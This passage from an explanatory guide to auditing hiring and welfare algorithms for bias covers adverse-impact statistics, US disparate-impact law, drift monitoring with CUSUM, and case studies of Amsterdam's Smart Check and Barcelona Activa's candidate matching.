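The argument for pooling is that many positions have too few applicants from a minority group to test separately. An auditor can get most of the benefit without the distortion by comparing the groups within each job and then averaging those comparisons, using a standard method such as Mantel–Haenszel. The average would still miss a vendor's models disfavouring one group for some jobs and another group for others, so the auditor should also report the results for each job. Bommasani and colleagues note that the official guidance for New York City's bias-audit law appears to merge data from different positions and employers.

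### Missing data and other limits

About 60% of the pymetrics applicants had no race recorded, and the researchers did not guess it. They expect their figures to understate total adverse impact, because some affected applicants were not counted and many positions had too few applicants of known race to be tested. This reasoning is convincing for the number of people affected, but the percentages could be too high or too low if applicants who report their race differ from those who don't, or if employers that collect it differ from those that don't.

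The study also has no data on how good the applicants were or whether the scores predicted performance, so it answers question 11 but not question 12. Some of the flagged models might pass Cleary's test, and others might be measuring something irrelevant to the job. The researchers could not tell whether pymetrics could have built an equally useful model with a smaller gap. They did not know how employers used the recommendations, some of which came in more than two grades. The results may not apply to vendors that score résumés or interviews.

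The gaps are a little surprising because pymetrics tried to prevent them. An earlier study that the company paid for found that seven of its models were constrained in training to avoid adverse impact. One plausible explanation is that the applicants for a given job differed from the people on whom the developers had checked the model. The pymetrics models learned to distinguish an employer's current staff from random profiles in pymetrics's database, and neither group matches the applicants.

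### Rejection by every employer

Bommasani and colleagues also looked at what happens to people who apply for several jobs that use the same vendor. Pymetrics kept an applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them for each new application. In 42 cases, different companies shared a model.

Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of its applicants, the figure would have been about 3%. Among those who applied to ten, 4% were not recommended for any. The researchers also calculated a more careful baseline from each position's own rejection rate, and the actual figure exceeded it for every number of applications. The same kind of baseline accurately predicted rejections in an older experiment, in which economists sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies.

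To see whether these people had applied for the wrong jobs, the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 models. Every applicant got at least 52 recommendations. But nobody applies for 495 jobs, and when the researchers restricted each person to models linked to their real applications by shared applicants, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1%. It would take 10 if the models' rejections were independent.

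Some applicants may be weak candidates for all the jobs they choose, so consistent rejection isn't necessarily a mistake. But one bad session with the games can also lead several employers to reject the same person. An auditor can't detect this from the impact ratio for a single position, or from a comparison of groups if the people rejected everywhere come from all the groups.

### What American law makes of these measures

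In the United States, adverse impact (lawyers usually say "disparate impact") can begin a legal case but doesn't decide it. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the part that covers employment, has set out three steps since Congress amended it in 1991:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity.
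3. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative with less impact.

The 0.8 ratio comes from the Uniform Guidelines of 1978, not from the statute. The Guidelines treat a selection procedure with adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, which means gathering evidence that the procedure is related to the job.

The Guidelines are now under attack from the government itself. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) is a Justice Department opinion of 9 June that the chair of the EEOC had requested. It concludes that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects alone and so push employers to make decisions by race. In the Office's view, disparate impact should serve only to expose practices that probably reflect intentional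 discrimination, and three limits follow:

- An employer need only show that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests and similar procedures are presumed to be job related.
- The applicant must prove that the particular practice caused the gap.
- The applicant must identify an alternative that works equally well, including in cost.

These limits, especially the third, would make a case against a selection model much harder to win. In the interview study, a light penalty removed a third of the Black/White gap with little loss of accuracy. Many people would call that a good alternative, but under the opinion an employer could reply that the penalized model is slightly less effective.

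The opinion also makes acting on a test result riskier, because it treats even a neutral measure as intentional discrimination if the employer adopts it to change the racial balance. A developer who penalises the gap between groups during training is arguably doing that. Fixing software that misrecognises some applicants' speech is much safer, because the aim is a more accurate score.

Executive agencies generally follow the Office's opinions, but courts don't have to. The opinion accepts that statistics can still help prove intentional discrimination, and it does not address age discrimination, which falls under a different statute. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, takes the opposite view of the law in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. She argues that the disparate-impact provisions still protect applicants whom AI screens out unfairly,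 and that the right question for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires.

The EEOC plans to withdraw the Guidelines. According to the National Law Review, one action would rescind the parts on validation and another would end the recordkeeping requirements. The EEOC probably separated the two because of the limits of its powers. As it explains, under Title VII it can make binding rules only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting, so the validation standards were always an interpretation of the statute. When the National Law Review article appeared, the EEOC had not issued a final rule on validation, but the government's agenda projected one for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC had sent the proposed rescission to the White House for review.

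Other parts of the government have not acted consistently. According to NT Lakis' *OPM removes Uniform Guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*, the federal personnel office dropped its references to the Guidelines from 31 July, though federal agencies must still use job-related procedures. But on 24 June, two weeks after the Justice Department's opinion, the White House's regulatory office renewed approval for collecting data under the Guidelines until June 2029 (DirectEmployers, 2026). The EEOC has voted 2–1 to propose ending its collection of data on the make-up of employers' workforces, according to the law firm Seyfarth. That data covers employees but not applicants, so it was never enough to calculate an impact ratio.

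Withdrawing the Guidelines would leave Title VII unchanged. Applicants could still bring disparate-impact cases under it, and the judge would decide what counts as a substantial gap or a business necessity. The EEOC would no longer officially back the 0.8 threshold, which might make significance tests and evidence of job relevance more important.

An Illinois law in effect since January 2026 forbids employers to use AI in hiring in ways that have a discriminatory effect, even if the effect is unintended. New Jersey also has rules on disparate impact, for which DCI Consulting (2026) has published a guide. An employer that hires in several states therefore still has good reason to calculate impact ratios for each job and to keep the evidence that its scores predict performance.

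## Whether the model behaves and is used consistently after deployment

Test results describe a model as it was when it was tested. Once an employer starts to rely on the scores, they must keep the properties found in testing, the people making decisions must use them the same way for everyone, and applicants must know that a model is scoring them. Questions 13 and 14 on the checklist cover the scores, and question 15 covers how people use them. The checklist has no separate question about telling applicants, but Hickman and colleagues treat it as part of deployment.

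### What changes after launch

Emergent bias typically arises when the relationship between the predictors and the outcome shifts after deployment, so that a model that was unbiased becomes biased. Several events can cause it, or look like it, and they affect different figures:

| What changes | Visible in the scores | Visible only in later performance ratings |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant pool | Average scores, d and selection rates move | Often nothing |
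| Coaching | Coached applicants score higher; d changes if most are from one group | Coached applicants perform below their scores |
| Leaked questions | Scores rise after the leak | Correlation with performance falls |
| Answers written with a language model | Answers become alike and scores bunch together | Correlation falls |
| The job | Nothing | Correlation falls; the model may underrate one group |
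| The software | Scores jump on the date of the update | Depends on the update |

Suppose the call-centre firm's test showed a gap of d = 0.15. At the cut-off, 30% of group A and 25% of group B passed, which gives an impact ratio of 0.83. After launch, 40% of group A's applicants buy coaching that raises their scores by half a standard deviation without making them better at the job. The gap grows to about 0.35. Group A's selection rate rises to about 38% while group B's stays at 25%, so the impact ratio falls to 0.66.

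A change in the job is the hardest change to notice because the scores look exactly as they did before. If the firm moves most of its customers from the telephone to written chat, speaking rate stops mattering, but the model still gives 0.30 points for each standard deviation of it. Slow speakers lose points for something the job no longer requires, and the firm will find out only when it compares scores with new ratings. Hickman and colleagues point out that language models are changing jobs as well as applications, since some employees now use them to do part of their work.

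A new applicant pool can create adverse impact even when the model works as well as ever. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, studied what happens when the share of good performers in a group changes, but good and poor performers in that group have the same predictors as before. If p is the share of good performers, then

selection rate = p × true positive rate + (1 − p) × false positive rate

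Suppose the model selects 70% of good performers and 20% of the others in both groups, and half of each group would be good at the job. Both groups then have a selection rate of 45%. If a rival employer opens near where most of group B lives and attracts many of its best applicants, the figures for group B might change like this:

| Good performers in group B | True positive rate | False positive rate | Selection rate | Precision |
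|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 20% | 45% | 78% |
| 30% | 70% | 20% | 35% | 60% |

The impact ratio drops from 1.00 to 0.78, although the model treats good and poor performers as it did before. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a model that does better than guessing can't keep selection rates equal through such a change unless the changes in the two groups exactly offset each other.

The firm can also use the formula in reverse. If group B's selection rate falls to 35%, the firm can estimate the group's share of good performers as (0.35 − 0.20) / (0.70 − 0.20) = 30%, without waiting a year for ratings. This assumes that predictor values haven't changed among good performers or among poor performers. Coaching violates that assumption, and the firm would then infer from the formula that group A's applicants had improved. As a remedy, Asiaee and Aryan propose setting new cut-offs for each group,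 which Hickman and colleagues consider illegal in hiring.

### A monitoring plan

To notice any of this, the firm needs to know which values to expect and how much they vary by chance. Suppose 300 people from group A and 200 from group B apply each quarter, and about 400 of each year's hires stay long enough to be rated. If nothing has changed, each value should stay within its normal range about 95% of the time.

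| Figure | Expected value | When to check | Normal range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of 200 stored interviews | Same as before | After every software update | No change |
| d between the groups | 0.15 | Every quarter | −0.03 to 0.33 |
| Impact ratio at the cut-off | 0.83 | Every quarter | 0.62 to 1.12 |
| Correlation between scores and ratings among hires | 0.16 | Every year | 0.06 to 0.26 |
| Group A's performance minus group B's at the same score | 0 | Every year | −0.2 to 0.2 |

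The expected correlation is 0.16 rather than 0.30 because the firm now hires the top 28% by score, which narrows the range of scores among hires. The uncertainty ranges don't account for error in the test results, so they should be a little wider.

An impact ratio below 0.8 would be a poor alarm for this firm, because the ratio would fall that low by chance in about four quarters out of ten even if nothing changed. The firm should still record it, since it could matter legally. Waiting for d to leave its normal range would cause few false alarms but could miss a moderate, lasting increase in the gap.

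The usual solution is a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up small excesses over time. The firm could use this one:

running total = last quarter's total + (d − 0.15) − 0.10, but never less than zero

The 0.10 is an allowance for chance, and the alarm goes off when the total passes 0.15. Suppose d is 0.20, 0.31, 0.30 and 0.32 in four successive quarters. Each value is inside the normal range, but the totals are 0, 0.06, 0.11 and 0.18, so the alarm goes off in the fourth quarter. If the true gap stayed at 0.15, this rule would give a false alarm less than once in 40 years on average. If the gap rose to 0.35, the rule would take about two quarters to detect it.

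Statisticians judge such an alarm by the time between false alarms and the delay in detecting a real change. *KAISEN* reports both for CUSUM alarms on gaps between groups in clinical models, but describes its work as an initial probe, not a validated tool.

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* tested CUSUM alarms on 21 combinations of model and dataset, with a simulated change after launch. Nine triggered the alarm within two steps of launch, because the correction for bias had never brought the gap below the chosen limit of 0.1. Five triggered it seven or eight steps after the change began. The other seven never did, including one whose gap rose from 0.01 to about 0.13 but did not stay high long enough. An employer should therefore test its alarm on simulated changes before relying on it, to learn what it would miss.

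### When to retrain

When an alarm goes off, the firm should look for the cause, since retraining is only sometimes the remedy. If a question has leaked, the firm should replace it. If the scores of the stored interviews changed after an update, the firm can go back to the old software until it has tested the new version. If the mix of applicants has changed, the model may not need to change. If the job has changed, however, the firm needs new ratings and probably new weights.

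Older advice on how often to check a model concerns biodata questionnaires, which ask applicants about their life history and attitudes. The scoring key for such a questionnaire is a simple selection model that gives points for answers associated with good performance in past employees. Hickman and colleagues cite work from 1977 and 1982 that recommends checking a key's validity every two to three years and building a new key if its validity has fallen.

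Some scoring keys stay valid for longer. Rothstein, Erwin and colleagues (1990), in *Biographical Data in Employment Selection*, studied a key for first-line supervisors, built from the answers of more than 10,000 supervisors at 39 organisations. Of 128 items, the developers kept the 41 that predicted performance in all five sets of organisations and whose link to performance they could explain in terms of the job. The key then predicted performance among about 11,000 supervisors at 79 organisations, and its validity was stable over time.

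This suggests that keys go out of date partly because developers fit them to one employer. The call-centre model, with thousands of possible predictors and 1,000 agents from one firm, is closer to the keys that need frequent checks. The supervisors' key also had an easier test in some respects, because the people in the studies used to build it were already in the job and had little reason to seek coaching or leaked answers. Over 90% of the supervisors in the final test were White and over 90% were men, so the result is little evidence of whether a key stays fair.

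Medical researchers have studied that question more directly. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* defines fairness drift as performance that changes differently across groups. The best evidence comes from Davis and colleagues, whose ten-year study of surgery at veterans' hospitals found widening gaps in accuracy between men and women. They also tested whether routine maintenance would help. An automatic detector raised an alarm when predicted risks drifted from actual rates across all patients, and each alarm could lead to the model being adjusted using recent cases.

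| Model predicts | Adjustments in ten years | Effect on the gap in accuracy between men and women |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 6 | Returned it to near its original size |
| Death | 2 | Made it grow less |
| Pneumonia | 4 | None |

Maintenance also improved the pneumonia model for both Black and White patients, but the gap that had opened between them remained. Maintenance improved the match between predicted risks and actual rates more for men than for women, and in later years the gap between men and women on this measure was larger than it would have been without maintenance. Men had about ten times as many operations as women, so a detector that pools all patients relies mostly on data from men.

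An employer that retrains should therefore run the old and new models on the same recent applicants and compare the results for each group before switching. It should also decide in advance when to stop using the scores altogether, a question that *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* leaves to future research. Davis and colleagues cite a hospital's sepsis-detection model that was out of use for a time because its alerts rose 43% early in the coronavirus pandemic. The call centre would have an obvious reason to stop if its software suddenly failed to transcribe one group's speech.

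### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam corrected its Smart Check model for bias, then found a different bias when it used the model on real people. Smart Check scored welfare applications to help the city decide which to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, so a mistaken flag does some harm even if the applicant eventually gets the money. The city gave journalists unusual access to the model and its results. The main accounts are the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, which covers the statistics.

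The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, using 15 predictors that did not include sex, age or nationality. It defined fairness as wrongly flagging the same share of each group. The first version failed by that definition:

| First version of the model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
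| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The difference is reversed in the last row, where a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch. The city chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the disparity was even larger for people with a non-Western nationality, who were wrongly flagged at almost twice the rate of people with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely than women to be wrongly flagged.

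The developers then reweighed the training data. Among past applicants who had needed investigation, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to everyone else. Among those who had not needed it, they did the reverse. In tests, the retrained model wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of both groups. In internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than the city's caseworkers.

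In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the corrected model. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The city had hoped for fewer investigations with a higher success rate, but it carried out more, and they were about as likely as before to find a problem. It ended the pilot in November 2023, after spending an estimated €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for consultants.

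Part of the failure came from the training data. More than half of the cases in it had needed investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. A model trained on such data will rate too many people as risky, and Lighthouse Reports says a higher cut-off could easily have fixed this.

The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and chance may have contributed. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 22% more women, or 98. Chance could easily produce that difference (z = 1.4). If the model wrongly flagged twice as many men and women, the difference would just reach statistical significance. The new weights may also have suited the applications on which the city had tested them, but not those that arrived a year or more later.

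Correcting for nationality also had a side effect that the city did not look for. Full-time parents were already more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged, and reweighing widened the gap. Later summaries can blur the differences between the versions' biases. For instance, the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* lists immigrants, women and parents together as the groups that Smart Check flagged too often, but the first version was biased against immigrants and the live version against women.

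Ending the pilot did not remove the bias, because the city went back to caseworkers who, according to its own analysis, also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Few organisations measure the bias of the process that a model would replace, so most cannot tell whether switching the model off makes decisions fairer.

### The Barcelona Activa audit

A model is usually only one step in a decision, and the other steps can also introduce gaps. Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, finds candidates for employers using TalentClue, a commercial search platform. Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited the whole process in *Applied and Filtered*, using about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022. Each entry pairs one candidate with one vacancy, so the same person can appear many times.

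| Stage | What happens | What the agency could not see or check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An employer submits a vacancy | Whether its requirements were discriminatory; the agency had no procedure for reviewing them |
| 2 | The agency gives the vacancy to one analyst | How that analyst's decisions compared with others' |
| 3 | The analyst chooses keywords and filters | Which keywords the analyst chose |
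| 4 | TalentClue searches its database | How it matched and ranked people; whether the analyst filtered by sex or age |
| 5 | TalentClue returns some profiles | Who was left out |
| 6 | The analyst draws up a shortlist | Why the analyst chose or rejected anyone |
| 7 | The employer interviews and hires | Whom it rejected, and why |

The totals looked fair. Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The shortlists looked different once Galdón-Clavell divided the vacancies by pay and hours and the candidates by age:

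| Vacancies or candidates | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Aged 46 to 55 | 10.4% | 13.3% | 0.77 |

Women did as well as men for part-time and low-paid jobs but worse for other jobs. The vacancies matched to women also paid €1,147 a year less on average than those matched to men. Women's matches paid less in 15 of the 20 sectors too, so the gap did not arise only because women look for work in lower-paid fields. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies but only 14.6% of those shortlisted.

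The near-equal totals are weaker evidence of fairness than they seem. Based on the two percentages, women were hired at about 93% of the men's rate. Very few entries reached an employer (about one in 200 for Spanish candidates), so a moderate difference in hiring could easily be statistically insignificant.

The differences in shortlisting do not prove discrimination, because the agency's data did not include candidates' skills or experience, and 24% of records did not give a gender. Galdón-Clavell argues that candidates' preferences cannot explain the gap in full-time work because analysts do the matching. That seems too strong, since a candidate who wants part-time work may say so in her profile. Differences are even harder to judge for smaller groups. Non-binary candidates were shortlisted in 3.5% of cases, against 11.9% for men, but they had only 285 entries. Spanish candidates were shortlisted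 more often than foreigners, but language skills, which the data did not include, might explain this.

People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of the city's workforce, but the data contained none at any stage. Perhaps they never registered, analysts used the age filter to exclude them, or somebody removed them when preparing the data. Nobody can tell which, because the agency did not record the use of filters.

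A shrinking gap between selection rates can overstate progress if the rates themselves are falling. In this audit, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, but the overall rate also halved, from about 18% to 9%. Halving both rates would by itself have cut the gap to about 3.3 points. The rest of the fall reflects a real narrowing: assuming equal numbers of men and women, the impact ratio rose from roughly 0.69 to 0.87. This narrowing may have come from fairer decisions or from a different mix of vacancies. The agency had recorded no retraining or deliberate attempt to reduce the gap.

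Galdón-Clavell, whose firm Eticas carries out such audits, concludes that employers should monitor continuously as well as commission periodic audits. The main obstacle is that the vendor and the deployer each hold only part of the evidence. TalentClue did not reveal its matching logic or any fairness tests to the agency or the auditors. The European Union's AI Act makes the provider of a high-risk system responsible for monitoring it after sale, but the deployer holds much of the necessary data, such as who was shortlisted. An employer is therefore most likely to get the vendor's records by requiring them in the contract.

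### Overriding the scores and copying them

The Barcelona analysts' choices left no trace, so nobody could compare how they treated different candidates. A firm that records each score and each final decision can do this easily. Suppose the call-centre model passes 90 of 300 applicants from group A and 50 of 200 from group B in a quarter, and recruiters may overrule it:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
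| Passed by the model | 90 of 300 (30%) | 50 of 200 (25%) |
| Passed by the model, then rejected by a recruiter | 5 of 90 (6%) | 8 of 50 (16%) |
| Failed by the model, then accepted by a recruiter | 15 of 210 (7%) | 2 of 150 (1%) |
| Finally selected | 100 of 300 (33%) | 44 of 200 (22%) |

The impact ratio is 0.83 for the model and 0.66 for the final decisions. The recruiters overruled the model in only 30 of 500 cases, but both kinds of override favoured group A. An auditor who tested only the model would miss this, and one who looked only at the final decisions might blame the model.

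Deciding whether to allow overrides is a dilemma. Hickman and colleagues cite research by Dietvorst and colleagues and by Downes and colleagues, which found that people who can change an algorithm or its output are more willing to use it but tend to make less valid decisions. Banning overrides may therefore lead recruiters to ignore the scores, while allowing unrestricted overrides gives up some of the model's accuracy.

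Whether overrides reduce accuracy depends on what the recruiters know. Suppose scores correlate 0.30 with performance, and recruiters make adjustments that are uncorrelated with the scores and whose standard deviation is half that of the scores. If the adjustments are also uncorrelated with performance, the correlation between the adjusted scores and performance falls to 0.27. If they correlate 0.15 with performance, it rises to 0.34. Overrides improve accuracy when that correlation is above about 0.07, so they can help if recruiters have even a little useful information that the model lacks. The research suggests that recruiters usually lack such information or misuse it.

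The best argument for letting people override a model is that it can fail in ways a person can see. A recruiter who watches a deaf applicant's interview and reads a garbled transcript knows the score is worthless. There is also little basis for removing people entirely. Zhao and Wei coded 40 works and found none establishing that a system can safely make final hiring decisions by itself.

The opposite danger is that people approve whatever the model suggests. Amsterdam tried to prevent this with written instructions and staff training. According to *Researchworthiness*, the entry on Smart Check in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether each flagged application really needed investigation, a second investigated it and a third made the final decision. Staff could also send applications for investigation that the model had not flagged. Such checks can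 correct both wrong flags and missed cases, but only if employees judge each case for themselves.

A reasonable compromise is to allow overrides for a short list of reasons, such as a failed recording or a qualification that the model cannot read. The recruiter should record the reason and, ideally, form an opinion of the applicant before seeing the score. If a recruiter overrides a score because of a bad transcript, the firm should look for other applicants whose transcripts have the same fault, since otherwise only those with an attentive recruiter will have their scores corrected. The firm should also compare override rates by group and by recruiter. A recruiter who never overrides the model may be copying its scores, which the firm can test by including a few cases with obviously wrong scores in training exercises.

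Consistent use also means using a score only for the purpose the firm tested. A score that predicts performance at the call centre is not evidence about what to pay someone or whom to promote to team leader, so the firm would need a new test for either use.

### Telling applicants

Hickman and colleagues say that employers should at least tell applicants that machine learning is evaluating them. In some places the law requires it:

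- Illinois requires employers to tell job applicants if a machine-learning model will evaluate them.
- New York City's Local Law 144 requires notice at least ten business days before an employer uses an automated hiring tool on a candidate who lives in the city. The employer must also have the tool audited every year and publish a summary of the results.
- The European Union's AI Act treats hiring systems as high-risk and requires deployers to tell people when such a system helps to make decisions about them. Galdón-Clavell notes that a 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027.

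None of these rules ensures that applicants learn why their score was low. An employer can comply with a notice requirement by adding a sentence to a long form.

Applicants tend to dislike being assessed by algorithms. For instance, they think less of automatically scored interviews that use facial expressions. Hickman and colleagues warn that such reactions may make lawsuits more likely. Supporters of explainable AI claim that applicants would react better if employers told them how a model was developed and how well it predicts performance. That may be true of a good model, but an honest account of a weak one could reasonably make applicants trust it less.

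Telling applicants more can also change how they behave. The call-centre model adds 0.35 points for every six extra customer-related words. An applicant who knows this can say twelve more and gain 0.70 points, which could be enough to turn a rejection into an interview. If the firm tells nobody, applicants who can pay a coach may find out anyway. It is probably fairest to tell everyone what the model considers, such as the content of their answers, and to keep the exact weights private. If publishing a predictor would make it useless, it was probably a poor measure of performance.

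A useful notice also explains how to ask for another form of assessment and how to report a fault. This also helps the firm, because a complaint about bad captions can arrive months before there is enough data to trigger an alarm.

People affected by a model can also help improve it if the developers ask them early enough. The Max Planck Society describes a study of benefit recipients' views on AI in welfare decisions, which recommends involving vulnerable groups in the design. Amsterdam did this to some extent by consulting a 15-member council that included benefit recipients. The council's objections led the city to drop age and several other variables. The council still opposed the project, arguing that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city went ahead.

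Public information about a model also needs to be kept up to date. The register's entry on Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, marks the model as "out of use" but still lists more equal treatment and fewer unnecessary investigations among its advantages. The city had stopped the pilot nearly two years before that change because it had found neither benefit.

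## How the checks depend on one another

A firm can ask all fifteen questions and still miss a fault, because some checks cannot detect some faults, even when done carefully. The table lists seven common faults, with the numbers of the relevant questions in brackets.

| Fault | Check that reveals it | Check that cannot | Why it cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A group is missing from the training sample | Counting people by group (1) | Cross-validation on the same sample (12) | The group is missing from the test too |
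| Supervisors' ratings are biased | Blind re-rating, or a second outcome (2) | Comparing scores with the ratings (12) | Scores and ratings contain the same error |
| Software mismeasures a predictor for one group | Measuring it by hand (3) | The gap in average scores (11) | A real difference can cause a gap or hide one |
| Training adds to the gap | Comparing d for scores with d for ratings (11) | Examining predictors one at a time (3, 4) | Each predictor may be sound; the fault is in how the model combines them |
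| The test sample consists of incumbents | Asking who was in it and when they recorded (9, 10) | Any statistic from that test (11, 12) | It contains no applicants |
| The applicant population has changed | Monitoring live scores and new ratings (13, 14) | Any test before the change | The change had not happened yet |
| Recruiters use the scores inconsistently | Comparing scores with final decisions (15) | Any test of the model alone | The scores do not include the recruiters' decisions |

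Some of these faults do more harm than others. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, introduced bias into the training data of seven datasets. They removed some or all of the disadvantaged group, changed some of its good outcomes to bad ones, and varied how well the predictors revealed group membership. Removing people did less harm than researchers usually assume, but biased outcomes could do far more when the predictors also revealed group membership. One would expect this if the predictors work similarly in both groups.

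Ceccon and colleagues could measure the harm because they left the test data clean. If an employer splits one flawed dataset at random, the test data will have the same flaws as the training data.

### Faults in both the training and the test data

*Whence Is A Model Fair?* (2025) points out that a random split gives the test sample much the same bias as the training sample. Testing on that sample therefore assumes that the bias will continue, even if its cause has gone.

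*Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) examines what happens when developers correct a model using only people who got through an earlier selection. Suppose past recruiters demanded more of group B. Among applicants, good performers from both groups score 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Among incumbents, good performers average 0.2 in group A and 0.6 in group B. A developer sets a cut-off for each group so that 70% of its good incumbents pass. With these cut-offs, 63% of good performers among group A's applicants pass, but only 47% among group B's. The correction leaves group B at a disadvantage because the earlier recruiters were harsher on it.

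Separate cut-offs are unsafe in American hiring anyway, but any correction that developers tune on incumbents can go wrong in the same way. Kallus and Zhou prove that, under certain conditions, the remaining unfairness always falls on the group that the earlier selection treated worse.

They also tried this on records of stop-and-frisk, the New York police practice of stopping and searching pedestrians. They trained a model to predict who was carrying a weapon, and set cut-offs so that, among people the police had stopped, it would target 11% of innocent people in every racial group. They then reweighted the records to match the city's population. The estimated share of innocent people targeted stayed at 11% for White people but rose to 14% for Black people, 15% for Black Hispanic people and 20% for White Hispanic people. These estimates assume that, within each precinct and racial group,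 people whom the police stopped resemble those they did not, which is hard to believe because officers are supposed to have a reason for a stop.

An employer can use the same reweighting if it has predictors for all its applicants, even though it has ratings only for those it hired. The employer gives more weight to incumbents who resemble the many applicants it rejected. This works only if recruiters based their decisions on information the employer recorded, and it cannot represent a kind of person the employer never hired.

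### How an accuracy test depends on the outcome

Testing a model on the right people does not help if their recorded outcomes are wrong, for example because supervisors rated one group unfairly low and the model reproduces those ratings. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a simulation in which researchers made the recorded outcomes for one group increasingly biased, and the predictions for that group kept matching them.

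A biased outcome can even make a model look fairer as it becomes less fair. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tested models that outline objects in pictures. The researchers corrupted some of the reference outlines but kept the correct ones for comparison. When they raised the level of corruption from 50% to 75% in a set of celebrity photographs, the gap between groups fell from 11.4 to 10.0 percentage points as measured against the corrupted outlines. Measured against the correct outlines, it rose from 5.5 to 17.0 points.

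The same problem affects estimates of how much accuracy a fairer model loses, since some of the lost accuracy may only be agreement with biased ratings. Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025) suggest in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* that fairness and accuracy could support each other if researchers measured both on data from a "fair world". Nobody has such data, so this approach requires assumptions about what a fair world would look like.

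A more practical approach is to find a second, better measure of the outcome for some of the people. In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) did this with 856 school students. They trained models on people's guesses about how the students would do, then tested them on how the students actually did. The call-centre firm could similarly train on supervisors' ratings, then test on the share of problems each agent solves, using a few hundred agents whose calls it assigned at random.

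### Tracing a gap to its cause

Suppose the call-centre firm builds its model from 1,000 incumbents, 600 from group A and 400 from group B, who all recorded their interviews in the same quiet office. It tests the model by k-fold cross-validation and works through the checklist. The last column shows which checks it must repeat after the repair described below.

| Question | First answer | Repeat after the repair? |
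|---|---|---|
| 1. Training sample like the applicants? | No, all incumbents | Yes |
| 2. Ratings fair? | Yes, blind re-rating found no difference | No |
| 3. Predictors equally accurate? | Yes, software and human transcripts agreed in both groups | Yes |
| 4. Groups differ on predictors? | By 0.10 standard deviations at most | Yes |
| 5. Training objective? | Accuracy alone | Only if the firm changes it |
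| 6. Protected characteristic used? | No | Only if the inputs change |
| 7. Proxies? | Weak; a second model picks the right group 54% of the time | Yes |
| 8. One set of weights suitable? | Yes, similar slopes | Yes |
| 9. Test sample like the applicants? | No, the same incumbents | Yes |
| 10. Test sample lagged? | No | Yes |
| 11. Gap? | d = 0.15, impact ratio 0.83 | Yes |
| 12. Equal accuracy? | Yes, a correlation of 0.30 in both groups | Yes, when new ratings arrive |
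| 13–15. Live use? | Not yet in use | Set new expected values for 13 and 14 |

The statistics look good, but the answers to questions 1, 9 and 10 show that they describe only incumbents. The firm therefore scores 1,000 new applicants, again split 600 and 400, without acting on the scores. The gap is now d = 0.40, up from 0.15. If the firm selects 30% of group A, the impact ratio is 0.59. The increase in the gap is 2.7 times the difference that chance typically produces between samples of this size, so the firm should look for a cause.

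In a linear model, the gap in points is the sum of each predictor's weight times the difference between the groups on that predictor:

| Predictor | Weight | A minus B, incumbents | Points | A minus B, applicants | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking rate | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.030 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| Customer-related words | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.140 |
| Length of pauses | −0.15 | −0.05 | 0.008 | −0.15 | 0.023 |
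| Total | | | 0.073 | | 0.193 |

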